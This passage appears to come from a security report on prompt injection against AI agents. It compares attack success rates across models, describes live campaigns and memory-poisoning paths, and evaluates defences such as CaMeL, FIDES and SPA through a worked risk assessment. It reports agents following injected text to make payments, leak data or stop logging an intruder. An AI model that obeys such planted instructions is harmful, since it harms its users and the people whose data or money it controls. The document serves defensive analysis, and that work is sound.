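| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | December 2026 | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | December 2026 | 64.7% |
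| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | December 2026 | 94.3% |

The July and December figures may come from different versions of the test, so a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point means little. The gap between 2% and 94% is too large to be explained by a change in test version. A company that runs an open model on its own computers could be using one that follows nearly every determined attacker's instructions.

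Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives October 2026 scores from OpenAI's own tests of 99.99% for direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection. GPT-6 Sol therefore failed about 0.01% of the direct tests and 2.87% of the indirect ones. The table omits these figures because OpenAI used a different test and the scores don't show how often attacks would succeed over 15 attempts.

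The same model can also have very different attack success rates in different products. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it used a computer through the graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. VentureBeat also reports that single attempts against Opus 4.8 in coding succeeded 7.03% of the time, which fell to 2.09% when Anthropic turned on its additional safeguards. In a browser, the safeguards reduced the rate from 31.5% to 0.5%.

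By July 2026, test results for browser-based prompt injection had improved greatly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. A sample of 129 can't establish that the success rate is zero, though. If attacks worked in 2% of similar scenarios, a test of that size would still have about a 7% chance of finding no successful attacks.

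A success rate of zero also applies only to the attacks in the test. Heaton (2026) recounts in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that all 720 attacks on Claude Code's auto mode failed in a test Anthropic commissioned, and that Johann Rehberger then succeeded with his own attack in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts.

Public contests help keep tests up to date. Gray Swan uses them to collect new attacks, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company relaunched its contest in October 2026 with a focus on agents and $300,000 in prizes. The prizes attract people with the time and skill to find unusual attacks, so contest attacks are closer to those of a determined attacker than to those on the average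 malicious web page.

### What repetition does to a small rate

An attacker can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a defence stops 99% of attacks, an attacker who sends 100 emails therefore has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives measured attack success rates for one, ten and 100 attempts on an older model, which can be compared with the formula's results. The table also includes some of the models already described.

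| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the success rate every time, and by more as the number of attempts grows, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks never succeed in half of all scenarios and succeed 2% of the time in the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is 1%, which the formula turns into 63% after 100 attempts. The actual figure would be only about 43%, because repeated attempts don't help in the half where attacks never succeed.

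An owner can't tell from the average whether their assistant is in the vulnerable half. If it is, the chance of a successful attack within 100 attempts is 87% in this example, which is higher than the simple formula suggests. An attacker who learns from each failure could have an even higher chance of success.

Some attackers don't care which victim they get. If someone sends one injection to 10,000 assistants and each has a 0.2% chance of following it, they can expect about 20 successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if all the assistants run the same model with the same settings, the attacker might get none with one wording and thousands with another.

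The relevant number of attempts depends on the source of the injected text. A stranger can email a mailbox as often as they like, though a spam filter may flag the messages. Someone who edits a document may get only one attempt before an employee reads it.

### Why a success rate doesn't measure severity

A success rate doesn't measure how much damage each success does. Suppose a shop has one agent that can only sort support tickets and another that can make payments of up to €50,000. The first follows 20% of injections, and each wrongly sorted ticket costs €5 to correct. The second follows 0.2% of injections. The average loss per attempt is €1 for the first agent and up to €100 for the second.

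An average success rate across attacks with different goals can also hide differences between them. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 was much more likely to list files than to copy the system's account file when the injection was in a README.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tries to account for severity by testing for specific consequences, including data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems, during long business tasks. This is more informative than counting any departure from the user's request. But PromptArmor designed the test scenarios, and a company whose agent has different tools would face different losses.

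### How often does real harm result?

Malicious text on the internet causes real harm only if an agent reads and follows it and someone suffers a loss as a result, so counting instances of such text doesn't measure the harm done.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two live campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented in July 2026. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up the search results and hid instructions where a human visitor wouldn't see them. One site imitated the documentation for a Python library and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the real DeBank site.

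Zscaler then ran its own agent against the sites with 26 models, and four made the fraudulent payment. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake DeBank site as genuine, but no model did when it could compare the site with the real one. These tests show that the attacks could work, but Zscaler reported no victims who lost money.

Several cases from earlier sections got further along the path, though none is a clear example of large, confirmed harm from an injection:

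| Case | Did someone plant the text? | Did a real user's agent follow it? | Was there a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarize with AI" buttons | Yes, 31 companies did | Microsoft doesn't know how often | Not known |
| False software documentation | Yes | Only Zscaler's own agent is known to have done so | None reported |
| Instruction file in a Downloads folder | Yes | Yes, it tried to install the package | No, security software stopped it |
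| Agent that stopped logging an intruder | Yes, according to Check Point | Yes, according to Check Point | Missing log entries at an unnamed company |
| Cline's unauthorised release | Probably | Not confirmed | About 4,000 downloads of an unwanted but legitimate program |

The shortage of confirmed losses could mean that attacks rarely work, that few criminals have tried, or that victims don't notice.

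Cross reports that IBM puts the average cost of a breach from prompt injection at $5.89 million. If that figure is right, some companies have had expensive incidents that they attribute to injection. But the average leaves out every attack that failed or went unnoticed, and it doesn't show how many breaches there were.

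## Which paths can be cut, and at what cost?

A developer can cut almost any path from untrusted text to harm, but the user's own work depends on the same paths. For example, blocking an assistant from sending email prevents it from leaking data that way but also stops it from replying to customers by email. The table lists the main defences in roughly the order an attack would encounter them.

| Defence | Arrow it removes | What an injection can still do | Work lost |
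|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sessions | From a stranger's text to the session with private data | Distort the result that the reading session passes on | Tasks that need the text and the private data together |
| Narrower credentials | From the agent to data and systems the task doesn't need | Misuse whatever the task does need | Tasks that turn out to need more access |
| Sandbox with permitted destinations | From the agent to most of the internet and the rest of the computer | Send data to a permitted service | Using sites that nobody has listed |
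| Lockdown Mode | From ChatGPT to the live web | Mislead the user, or use any apps left on | Live browsing, Deep Research, Agent Mode |
| Human approval | From the agent straight to a consequential action | Anything the person approves | Time, attention and unattended work |
| Information-flow control | From untrusted text to consequential actions, and from secrets to people who may not read them | Cause harm through permitted calls | Tasks in which a stranger's text has to decide what happens |

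### Separate sessions for untrusted text and private data

In this design, one session reads the untrusted text and has no tools or private data. A second session has the private data and receives only the first session's result. This split is one way to follow Meta's Rule of Two.

Suppose a company sorts customer emails this way. The reading session puts each email in one of eight categories and marks it urgent or not. The second session then opens the customer's record and drafts a reply. An attacker who injects instructions into an email can choose among 8 × 2 = 16 results, or log₂ 16 = 4 bits of influence per email. The attacker could send a complaint to the wrong department, but couldn't pass the second session an instruction to forward the customer's record.

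The protection depends on the result having a fixed form. If the reading session returned a free-text summary, it could copy the injection into the summary, and the second session would then read it. Costa and colleagues therefore rank results by how much information they can carry, from yes/no answers through fixed lists to free text. A policy can then accept a yes/no answer taken from an email but refuse a paragraph. Even a manipulated yes/no answer can lose a company a lot of money, though, if the question is whether a supplier has confirmed its new bank details.

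A memory or folder shared by both sessions would reconnect them. The separation also rules out some useful work, such as comparing a supplier's letter with a confidential contract. An isolated session could read both documents, but its answer would be both untrusted and secret, so software would have to control where the answer went.

### Narrower and shorter-lived credentials

A credential that covers only the current task removes the arrows to everything else, as a single-repository token would have done in the GitHub case. OpenAI's guide for companies describes how to issue credentials for each task:

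1. A request creates a task token, which records who asked, which agent is doing the work and what the work is for.
2. The agent's software exchanges that token for a short-lived credential that covers one system and one kind of action.
3. The system checks the agent's authority when the agent tries to act.
4. The credential expires when the task ends. If the task needs more access, the agent pauses until someone grants it.

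Giving credentials a short lifetime mainly limits what a thief can do with a stolen one later. It does little against an injection that acts at once, because the credential has to work while the agent is working. Stopping the task may not cancel tokens the agent has passed to other services, so security staff also have to cancel those.

OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push employees towards less supervised tools. For example, an employee who copies customer records into a personal chatbot because the company's agent can't open them bypasses all the company's limits. OpenAI doesn't measure how much work narrower credentials prevent.

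### Sandboxes and lists of permitted destinations

The software that runs an agent's loop doesn't necessarily provide a sandbox, so someone has to set one up.

OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that is fixing a bug when it reads an instruction in the repository to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. Repository rules can block both changes, and network limits can stop data from leaving. If the agent can propose code but not merge it, the worst remaining outcome is a harmful proposal that a reviewer has to catch.

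Developers using Codex can restrict its internet access to listed domains and to certain types of web request. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) shows the settings page, which warns developers about the risk of turning on internet access. A short list blocks most destinations, but it doesn't stop an agent from sending data to an attacker's account on a permitted service, as happened in the Claudy Day attack. It also blocks documentation and packages that the agent needs from unlisted sites.

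One solution is to make a new list for every task. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses the user's request to derive rules for tools, file paths and network destinations. It does this before the agent reads anything untrusted, and asks the user to confirm the rules. An agent fixing one file would get access to the files it needs instead of the whole project. The software blocks calls that break a rule and asks the user about unclear ones, including commands that seem to hide their contents through unusual encoding.

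The researchers tested ClawGuard with five models. On three benchmarks of injections in web pages and other content, the models resisted at least 92.78% of attacks without ClawGuard and 100% with it. ClawGuard did less well on a benchmark of malicious skills, where it raised average resistance from 56.67% to 86.67%. It relies on a language model to judge whether a new skill is safe, so its protection there isn't based entirely on fixed rules. The researchers report little loss of useful work.

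### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that turns off or limits features an injection could use to send data out. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page, describes these changes:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Limited to saved copies of pages, which may be out of date |
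| Images in replies | ChatGPT may not show them or fetch them from the web |
| Deep Research and Agent Mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | Can't use the network |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off, but users can still upload files |
| Memory and uploads | Unchanged |
| Codex's network access | Unchanged |

These limits would have closed several routes described earlier. ShadowLeak needed Deep Research to open the attacker's web address, and ZombieAgent needed ChatGPT to make a live request for each character. When the model reads saved pages, no request reaches the attacker's server.

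Lockdown Mode's protection for connected apps depends on the account. On personal accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when either conflicts with its protections. In a company's managed workspace, it doesn't automatically turn off every app, and administrators choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them not to allow writing to a trusted app unless they can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result. The Gemini calendar attack is an example of what can happen otherwise.

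Lockdown Mode doesn't stop injections from reaching the model. A malicious instruction in an uploaded file or a saved web page can still make an answer wrong. Lockdown Mode also leaves memory unchanged, so an injection might plant an instruction there that takes effect later, in a chat where the user has turned the mode off. OpenAI lets users turn it off for a single chat, which is convenient when they need live information but restores the removed paths.

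At launch, OpenAI said most users didn't need the setting. It is mainly useful to people who handle sensitive data and can do without the features it disables. Someone who bought ChatGPT for Deep Research would lose that feature.

### Human approval, and approval by habit

Requiring approval lets a person stop a consequential action before the agent takes it. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat in the VS Code editor can read on its own but asks before making other tool calls. Approval works if the person notices when a request doesn't match the task.

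The number of approval requests can make that difficult. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* tested a browser agent on a simulated copy of GitLab, a site for sharing code, where the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote something. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the agent still needed an average of 3.65 approvals per task because it had to ask before clicking, typing or opening a page.

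People who see many approval requests may start approving them by habit. *Optimizing Agent Planning* cites earlier research on this "confirmation fatigue", Narisetty and colleagues and Summers and colleagues give similar warnings, and Invariant Labs remarks that many users choose "Always Allow". None of them measured how often users of AI agents approve requests without reading them. The experiments in *Optimizing Agent Planning* also assume that the person would stop every attack, so they show how many interruptions a defence saves but not how reliable the remaining approvals are.

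More specific approval requests might help. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. "Pay €4,200 to an account this supplier has never used" gives an approver a reason to stop that "Allow the payment tool?" doesn't. The software should take these details from the tool call, because an attacker might influence the model's description of it.

Approval also delays work. An agent that first needs approval at midnight may do nothing until someone arrives in the morning. Information-flow control can reduce the number of requests by requiring approval only when a call would break a rule.

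### How labels combine

Information-flow control enforces the labels described earlier by checking them before each tool call. If a label (t, R) records whether data is trusted (t) and who may read it (R), two labels combine like this:

(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (min(t₁, t₂), R₁ ∩ R₂)

Language models make this harder because nobody can reliably tell which part of the context influenced an output. The safe approach is to assume that all of it did and give the output the combined label of everything the model has read. Once the model reads one email from a stranger, every later decision is labelled untrusted, so these checks would often block an ordinary agent. CaMeL, FIDES and SPA avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions, in different ways.

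### One email through CaMeL

In CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, one model writes a complete plan before any tool returns data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL combines Willison's 2023 pattern, in which a separate model handles untrusted text, with tags that record where each value came from and who may read it.

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to summarise the newest message in her team's mailbox and email the summary to Ben. Ana, Ben and Carla may read the mailbox. The newest message comes from an attacker and contains an injection to send the summary to an outside address instead. In simplified form, CaMeL's planning model writes:

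```
message = read_newest("team mailbox")
summary = isolated_model("Summarise this", message)
send_email(to=Ben, body=summary)
```

The request then goes through these steps:

1. The planning model writes the program from Ana's request and the tool descriptions. It never sees the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the message. It tags the message as coming from an outsider and readable by Ana, Ben and Carla.
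3. A second model, which has no tools, writes the summary. It may follow the injection and write something false, but it can't add a line to the program. The summary keeps the message's tags.
4. Before sending, the interpreter runs the policy for the email tool. In this example, the policy requires that the address come from Ana and that the recipient be allowed to read the summary. Ben passes both checks, so the email goes to him.

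If the summary had also drawn on Ana's private notes, only Ana would be permitted to read it ({Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ana} = {Ana}), and the policy would block sending it to Ben.

If Ana asks the assistant to send the summary to the contact named in the message, the address comes from the outsider, so the policy blocks the call or requires her approval. This stops the data-flow attack described earlier, but it also interrupts Ana when the message is genuine.

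According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded, but it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simpler defences that add a prompt or a filter.

CaMeL also needs some preparation. The planning model writes code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so each tool's description must specify the exact form of its output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that this information was missing from AgentDojo's standard descriptions and had to be added. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools.

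The fixed plan is a more serious restriction. If Ana asks the assistant to do whatever is on today's to-do list, the planning model can't write the steps without reading the list.

### FIDES: choosing when to read

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2025, lets the model continue planning as results arrive. When a tool returns data that would make the context less trusted or more secret, the software stores the data and shows the model only a name for it. The model can then do one of three things:

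- pass the stored data to another tool without reading it
- have an isolated model extract an answer in a fixed form
- read the data, which makes the context untrusted or more secret and restricts later tool calls

In the example with Ben, FIDES could send the summary without the planning model reading the message. For the to-do list, the model could read the items, but any item that involved a consequential action would then need approval.

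With its policy checks on, FIDES stopped every attack on AgentDojo. It also completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, attacks got through, and the extra steps reduced task completion by 6.3%. Hiding the text alone doesn't stop attacks, because the model can still read it.

Comparisons with undefended agents can make these systems look worse than they are. *Optimizing Agent Planning*, from a Microsoft team that shares members with the FIDES team, reports that defences of this kind reduce task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo. It also notes that the undefended agent acts without asking for approval, which many companies wouldn't allow. The researchers instead used a basic agent that had to ask before every consequential action, and counted the approvals each design needed. The results below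 are for o3-mini.

| Agent | AgentDojo tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed across completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

Prudentia, the researchers' own extension of FIDES, gives the model the rules so that it can plan around them. It can also ask a person to approve a document instead of each action based on it. A to-do list with ten items might then need one approval instead of ten, but the person would have to read the whole list carefully, because approval makes everything in it trusted.

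How far Prudentia reduces approvals compared with FIDES depends on the model. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, but Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% compared with 75.7%.

### SPA: keeping labels between requests

SPA (Girrens and Wang, August 2026) labels information that an agent keeps for later requests. As in CaMeL, a model writes the whole plan before any tool runs. SPA then checks every step against the labels and rejects the plan if any step fails. The model doesn't get a second try, so it can't keep adjusting an unsafe plan until the checker accepts it.

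When a task ends, SPA stores the results with their labels. The planning model for a later request receives a description of each result, such as "invoice details from Acme", but not the contents. In the earlier false-invoice example, SPA stores the attacker's account number as untrusted, then rejects the next day's payment because the payment tool requires trusted input. It would also reject payment of a genuine invoice unless the payment details came from a trusted source.

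Unlike FIDES, SPA also restricts actions that depend on a secret. In the earlier salary example, any step that depends on the salary would be treated as secret too, so the checker would block requests to open either public page.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, on AgentDojo and on AgentDojo-MQ, their version of it that splits each task into several requests. On AgentDojo, they ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks for each configuration.

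| Test | Label checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| AgentDojo | On | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | Off | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | On | 0.2% | 35.3% |

Writing the plan in advance seems to have stopped most of the 949 attacks on AgentDojo. The label checks stopped the remaining four, but they nearly halved the share of tasks completed. This result probably understates the value of the labels, because the attack mostly tried to change the agent's actions. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that it barely tested false values stored for a later request. The 0.2% in the last row includes two runs that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan.

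SPA probably loses so many tasks partly because it sets one minimum level of trust for all of a tool's inputs. FIDES can require a trusted address but accept an untrusted message body. If SPA's email tool required trusted input, it would reject Ana's summary for Ben because a stranger's message influenced the text. Girrens and Wang suggest setting a separate minimum for each input as a future improvement.

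CaMeL, FIDES and SPA all stopped the attacks in their AgentDojo tests. Their scores don't show which design is best, because the researchers used different models and baselines, so it is more useful to compare which tasks each design makes impossible or hands back to a person.

### Do these defences hold when attackers adapt?

The AgentDojo results mostly come from attacks that predate the defence being tested. Filters and specially trained models also did well on fixed attacks until Nasr and colleagues adapted the attacks to those defences. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues argued that defences outside the model needed the same kind of test, and carried out a small one.

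Progent checks the name and inputs of each tool call against rules, but doesn't track where the inputs came from. A language model writes and updates the rules. Researchers tested Progent with an adaptive attack, trying to persuade the model that a harmful action was a necessary step it had already authorised.

Progent reduced the average success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded even less often. But the adaptive attack's disguise may have made its instruction less persuasive to the agent, so its low success rate could reflect a weak attack. The researchers used one type of adaptive attack and one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The work hasn't been peer-reviewed, and their company builds security tools of this kind.

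Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The defence did not cause every failure, since *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some AgentDojo injections overwrite information the task needs, such as the contents of a bill the agent has to pay. But the overwriting can't explain the whole drop, because the undefended agent faced the same tasks.

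*AutoDojo* (2026) offers some independent support for restricting actions. It automatically rewrites injections to get past the defence in place. The defences that resisted best were CaMeL and another system, ROPE, both of which limit where a tool's inputs may come from. A detector can learn to recognise the rewritten attacks, but the attacker can then rewrite them again, whereas no rewording changes where an input such as an address came from.

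Neither study settles the matter. Narisetty and colleagues say the next test should use attacks that stay within the actions the rules already allow.

### What information-flow control can't stop

Labels can be wrong from the start. CaMeL, FIDES and SPA all treat the user's request as trusted, so they would give a trusted label to a request that an attacker filled in through a link, as in Reprompt. In the deployed version of FIDES, data without a label counts as trusted, according to Narisetty and colleagues. A developer who forgets to label one source could open a path without noticing.

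CaMeL and FIDES also trust tool descriptions. SPA has an optional mode that hides them from the planning model, but about 75% of runs in that mode failed because the software couldn't match the plan to the available tools.

Someone also has to write the policies. CaMeL's policies are small programs, and a mistake in one can allow a harmful call or block useful work. SPA uses the same rule everywhere, but a person still has to decide how much trust each tool requires and how secret its output is. A company has to make those decisions again whenever it adds a tool.

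Summers and colleagues propose moving some of this work into the database, where an administrator could write a rule once for every agent. One of their rules removes any result that draws on unchecked text. In the Supabase case, this would have hidden the attacker's ticket from the agent, along with every genuine ticket that a person or program hadn't yet checked. The prototype barely slows most database queries, but it can't track data after it leaves the database.

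An attacker can still cause harm through permitted actions even when the labels and policies are correct. In the CaMeL example, the attacker can't change who gets the summary but may be able to change what it says. Ben could receive an email from Ana's assistant with a false deadline or a request to pay a new account. Sending that email meets the policy because Ana asked for a summary and Ben is allowed to read it.

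The same problem arises when the only reader is the user. CaMeL is explicitly not designed to stop attacks that only produce misleading text, and FIDES doesn't normally check the agent's answers to the user. SPA can hide untrusted parts of an answer, but any summary of a stranger's email is untrusted, so a rule strict enough to stop the deception would also hide the summary the user asked for. The software could instead warn the user that the answer relies on a stranger's text, but the user would still have to decide whether to believe it.

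## How would one assess a particular agent?

To assess an agent, an analyst lists the complete paths from untrusted text to harm, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, and works out how much a control would reduce the expected harm. The example below and all its numbers are invented.

An online furniture shop uses an agent to answer customer emails. Each email starts a separate session. The agent reads the email, looks up the customer's account, drafts a reply and can issue refunds of up to €200 each. The shop's software sends the draft without anyone checking it. The agent also keeps a file of notes, such as "the blue lamp is often missing a screw", and reads it at the start of every session.

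| Part of the system | What it includes | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Emails from anyone | Send an injection |
| Readable data | Every customer's name, address and orders, through one service account | Read other people's records |
| Tools | Look up an account, send a reply, issue a refund, write a note | Choose the record, the recipient, the bank account or the text |
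| Outbound channels | Replies to any email address, refunds to any bank account | Receive data or money |
| Memory | One notes file for all cases | Leave an instruction for later cases |

Following the arrows on the graph from the inbox gives four complete paths:

1. **Stolen records:** The agent looks up other customers and puts their details in its reply to the attacker.
2. **False refunds:** The agent sends refunds to the attacker's bank account.
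3. **Diverted refunds:** The agent writes a note that refunds now go to a certain account. In later cases, it sends other customers' refunds there.
4. **Copied replies:** The agent writes a note that every reply needs a copy to a certain address. In later cases, the attacker receives other customers' details.

The last two paths each span two sessions. The attacker sends nothing in the second session, where the only email comes from a genuine customer.

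### Putting numbers on the paths

The expected loss is the average loss over many emails:

Expected loss per email = A × S × Σ(Cᵢ × Lᵢ)

A is the chance that an email carries an attack, and S is the chance that the attack steers the model. For each path i, Cᵢ is the chance that a steered agent completes the path, including the chance that the attacker tries it, and Lᵢ is the resulting loss. The symbol Σ means the sum over all paths.

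Suppose the shop receives 100,000 emails a year, one in 1,000 carries an attack, and 1% of attacks steer the model. The shop then gets 100 attacks a year, of which one, on average, steers the model. The expected loss for the year therefore equals the expected loss from one steered case.

| Path | Chance of completion | Loss if completed | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen records | 40% | 2,000 records at €10 each: €20,000 | €8,000 |
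| False refunds | 50% | Ten refunds of €200: €2,000 | €1,000 |
| Diverted refunds | 25% | Two later refunds of €150: €300 | €75 |
| Copied replies | 25% | 20 later records at €10 each: €200 | €50 |
| Total | | | €9,125 |

The false refunds cost €2,000 because the €200 limit applies to each refund and nothing limits how many the agent can issue.

On the two-session paths, an attacker has to steer the model twice, first with the email and then with the note. The example assumes that a planted note stays in the file for 2,000 cases and that the agent follows it in 1% of them, or 20 cases. All 20 involve a customer's record, and two involve a refund. The 1% is probably too low, since a model may well be more likely to follow its own notes than a stranger's email.

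A single year can also be much worse than the average. With these numbers, the shop would lose its customer records in about one year in three, and each theft would cost €20,000.

### Applying two controls

The shop now adds two controls outside the model:

- **Narrower lookup:** Software identifies the customer from the sender's verified email address and lets the agent open only that account.
- **Fixed refund destination:** The payment system sends a refund only to the card that paid for the order, and only once per order.

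The last column shows the result if attacks steer the model ten times as often.

| Path | Before the controls | After the controls | After the controls, with S at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen records | €8,000 | €0 | €0 |
| False refunds | €1,000 | €100 | €1,000 |
| Diverted refunds | €75 | €0 | €0 |
| Copied replies | €50 | €50 | €5,000 |
| Total | €9,125 | €150 | €6,000 |

False refunds are now the largest risk. An attacker can still get an undeserved refund, but only for something they bought from the shop, which in this example means one refund of €200. The narrower lookup doesn't reduce the risk of copied replies, because the agent has a good reason to open each customer's account when handling that customer's case.

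If S rises from 1% to 10%, the loss from false refunds rises tenfold, while the loss from copied replies rises a hundredfold because it grows with the square of S. Copied replies then cost the shop five times as much as false refunds. Switching to a cheaper model could cause a change this large, since success rates on the same test range from about 2% to 94% across models.

A third control would be software that addresses each reply only to the customer who wrote in, so the agent could not copy replies to an attacker. It would save the shop €50 a year at the original steering rate and €5,000 at the higher one.

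### How Google DeepMind estimates the risk

Google DeepMind has tested a similar agent, one that can read and send email for a user. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, published in January 2025, describes the test:

1. The researchers give the agent an invented conversation in which the user has mentioned something private, such as a passport number.
2. The user asks for a summary of their latest email, which the attacker wrote.
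3. The attack succeeds if the agent emails the private information to the attacker. It fails if the agent only summarises the email.
4. The researchers repeat this with many different conversations. The attacker doesn't know what they contain, so the same injection has to work for whatever secret is there.

Three automated methods generate the injections. In Actor Critic, an attacking model suggests a text, receives a score for how likely the text is to work, and revises it. Beam Search starts with a plain request for the data and adds random tokens, keeping those that raise the score. Tree of Attacks with Pruning rewrites the text using only the agent's replies, without a score.

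The result is an attack success rate, which corresponds to S × C for a single path. It would help the furniture shop estimate the risk of stolen records, but it wouldn't cover refunds or notes. The method leaves out how many attacks arrive and how much the stolen data is worth. Two of the three attack methods use scores that someone emailing the shop wouldn't see, so they may overestimate S for that attacker. Google wants the attacks to be as strong as possible because a failed weak attack reveals little.

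In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, a response to Google's post, Willison (2025) worries that this kind of testing leads to better filters, even though an attacker needs to succeed only once. For example, the furniture shop's agent resists 99% of attacks, but the shop still expects to lose €9,125 a year before it adds the controls.

Google's later method is closer to the before-and-after comparison in the example. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a catalogue of attacks that Google collects from its own testers, automated attacks, outside researchers and public reports. Google generates variants of each attack and runs them against several of its applications, including Gmail and Docs, with and without a given defence. It also keeps some variants out of training so that it can test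 a retrained detector on examples the detector hasn't seen.

This measures what a defence adds in a working product, which the 2025 test didn't do. But Gavish gives no success rates, so outsiders can't use the results to estimate S for Gmail.

### Using OWASP's lists

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, maintains lists of the main risks in AI applications. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers agents that can do more than their job requires. It gives three causes, all of which the furniture shop has:

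- **Excessive functionality:** The reply tool can write to any address, although the job only requires answering the sender.
- **Excessive permissions:** The service account can read every customer's record.
- **Excessive autonomy:** Nobody has to approve a refund.

OWASP separates measures that prevent harm from those that only limit it, such as activity logs and rate limits. If the shop had limited the agent to one refund per case instead of fixing the destination, a false-refund attack would have been just as likely to succeed, but the loss from a successful attack would have fallen from €2,000 to €200.

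Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in the 2026 list, which OWASP (2026) checked against thousands of real incidents. According to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the incident data counted for 25% of the ranking and came from 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify.

Prompt injection ranked first only because experts rated it so highly. It wouldn't have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. A low count could also have other causes, so an analyst can't use it to estimate A.

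OWASP also has a separate list for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce its ten entries, which an analyst can compare with the shop's agent:

| OWASP entry | Where it appears in the shop's agent |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | All four paths |
| Tool misuse | False and diverted refunds |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The service account that reads every record |
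| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A supplier could change one of the tools |
| Unexpected code execution | Doesn't apply, since the agent can't run code |
| Memory and context poisoning | The notes file |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Doesn't apply, since there is only one agent |
| Cascading failures | One bad note affects many cases |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A customer believes a false reply |
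| Rogue agents | The agent does harm without an attacker |

The entries overlap, so counting how many apply to an agent doesn't show how risky it is. They are more useful for finding what an assessment has missed. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) illustrates the trust entry with a case in which a poisoned memory leads an assistant to vouch for a fraudulent supplier payment, which an employee then approves.

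A planted note could also make the agent tell the shop's customers to pay an outstanding balance into the attacker's account. Suppose the agent did this in 20 later cases and one customer paid €500. With a 25% chance that the agent writes the note, the expected loss from this fifth path is €125 a year, the largest risk left after the two controls.

### What a severity score leaves out

Companies often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10, to decide which software flaws to fix first. The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk".

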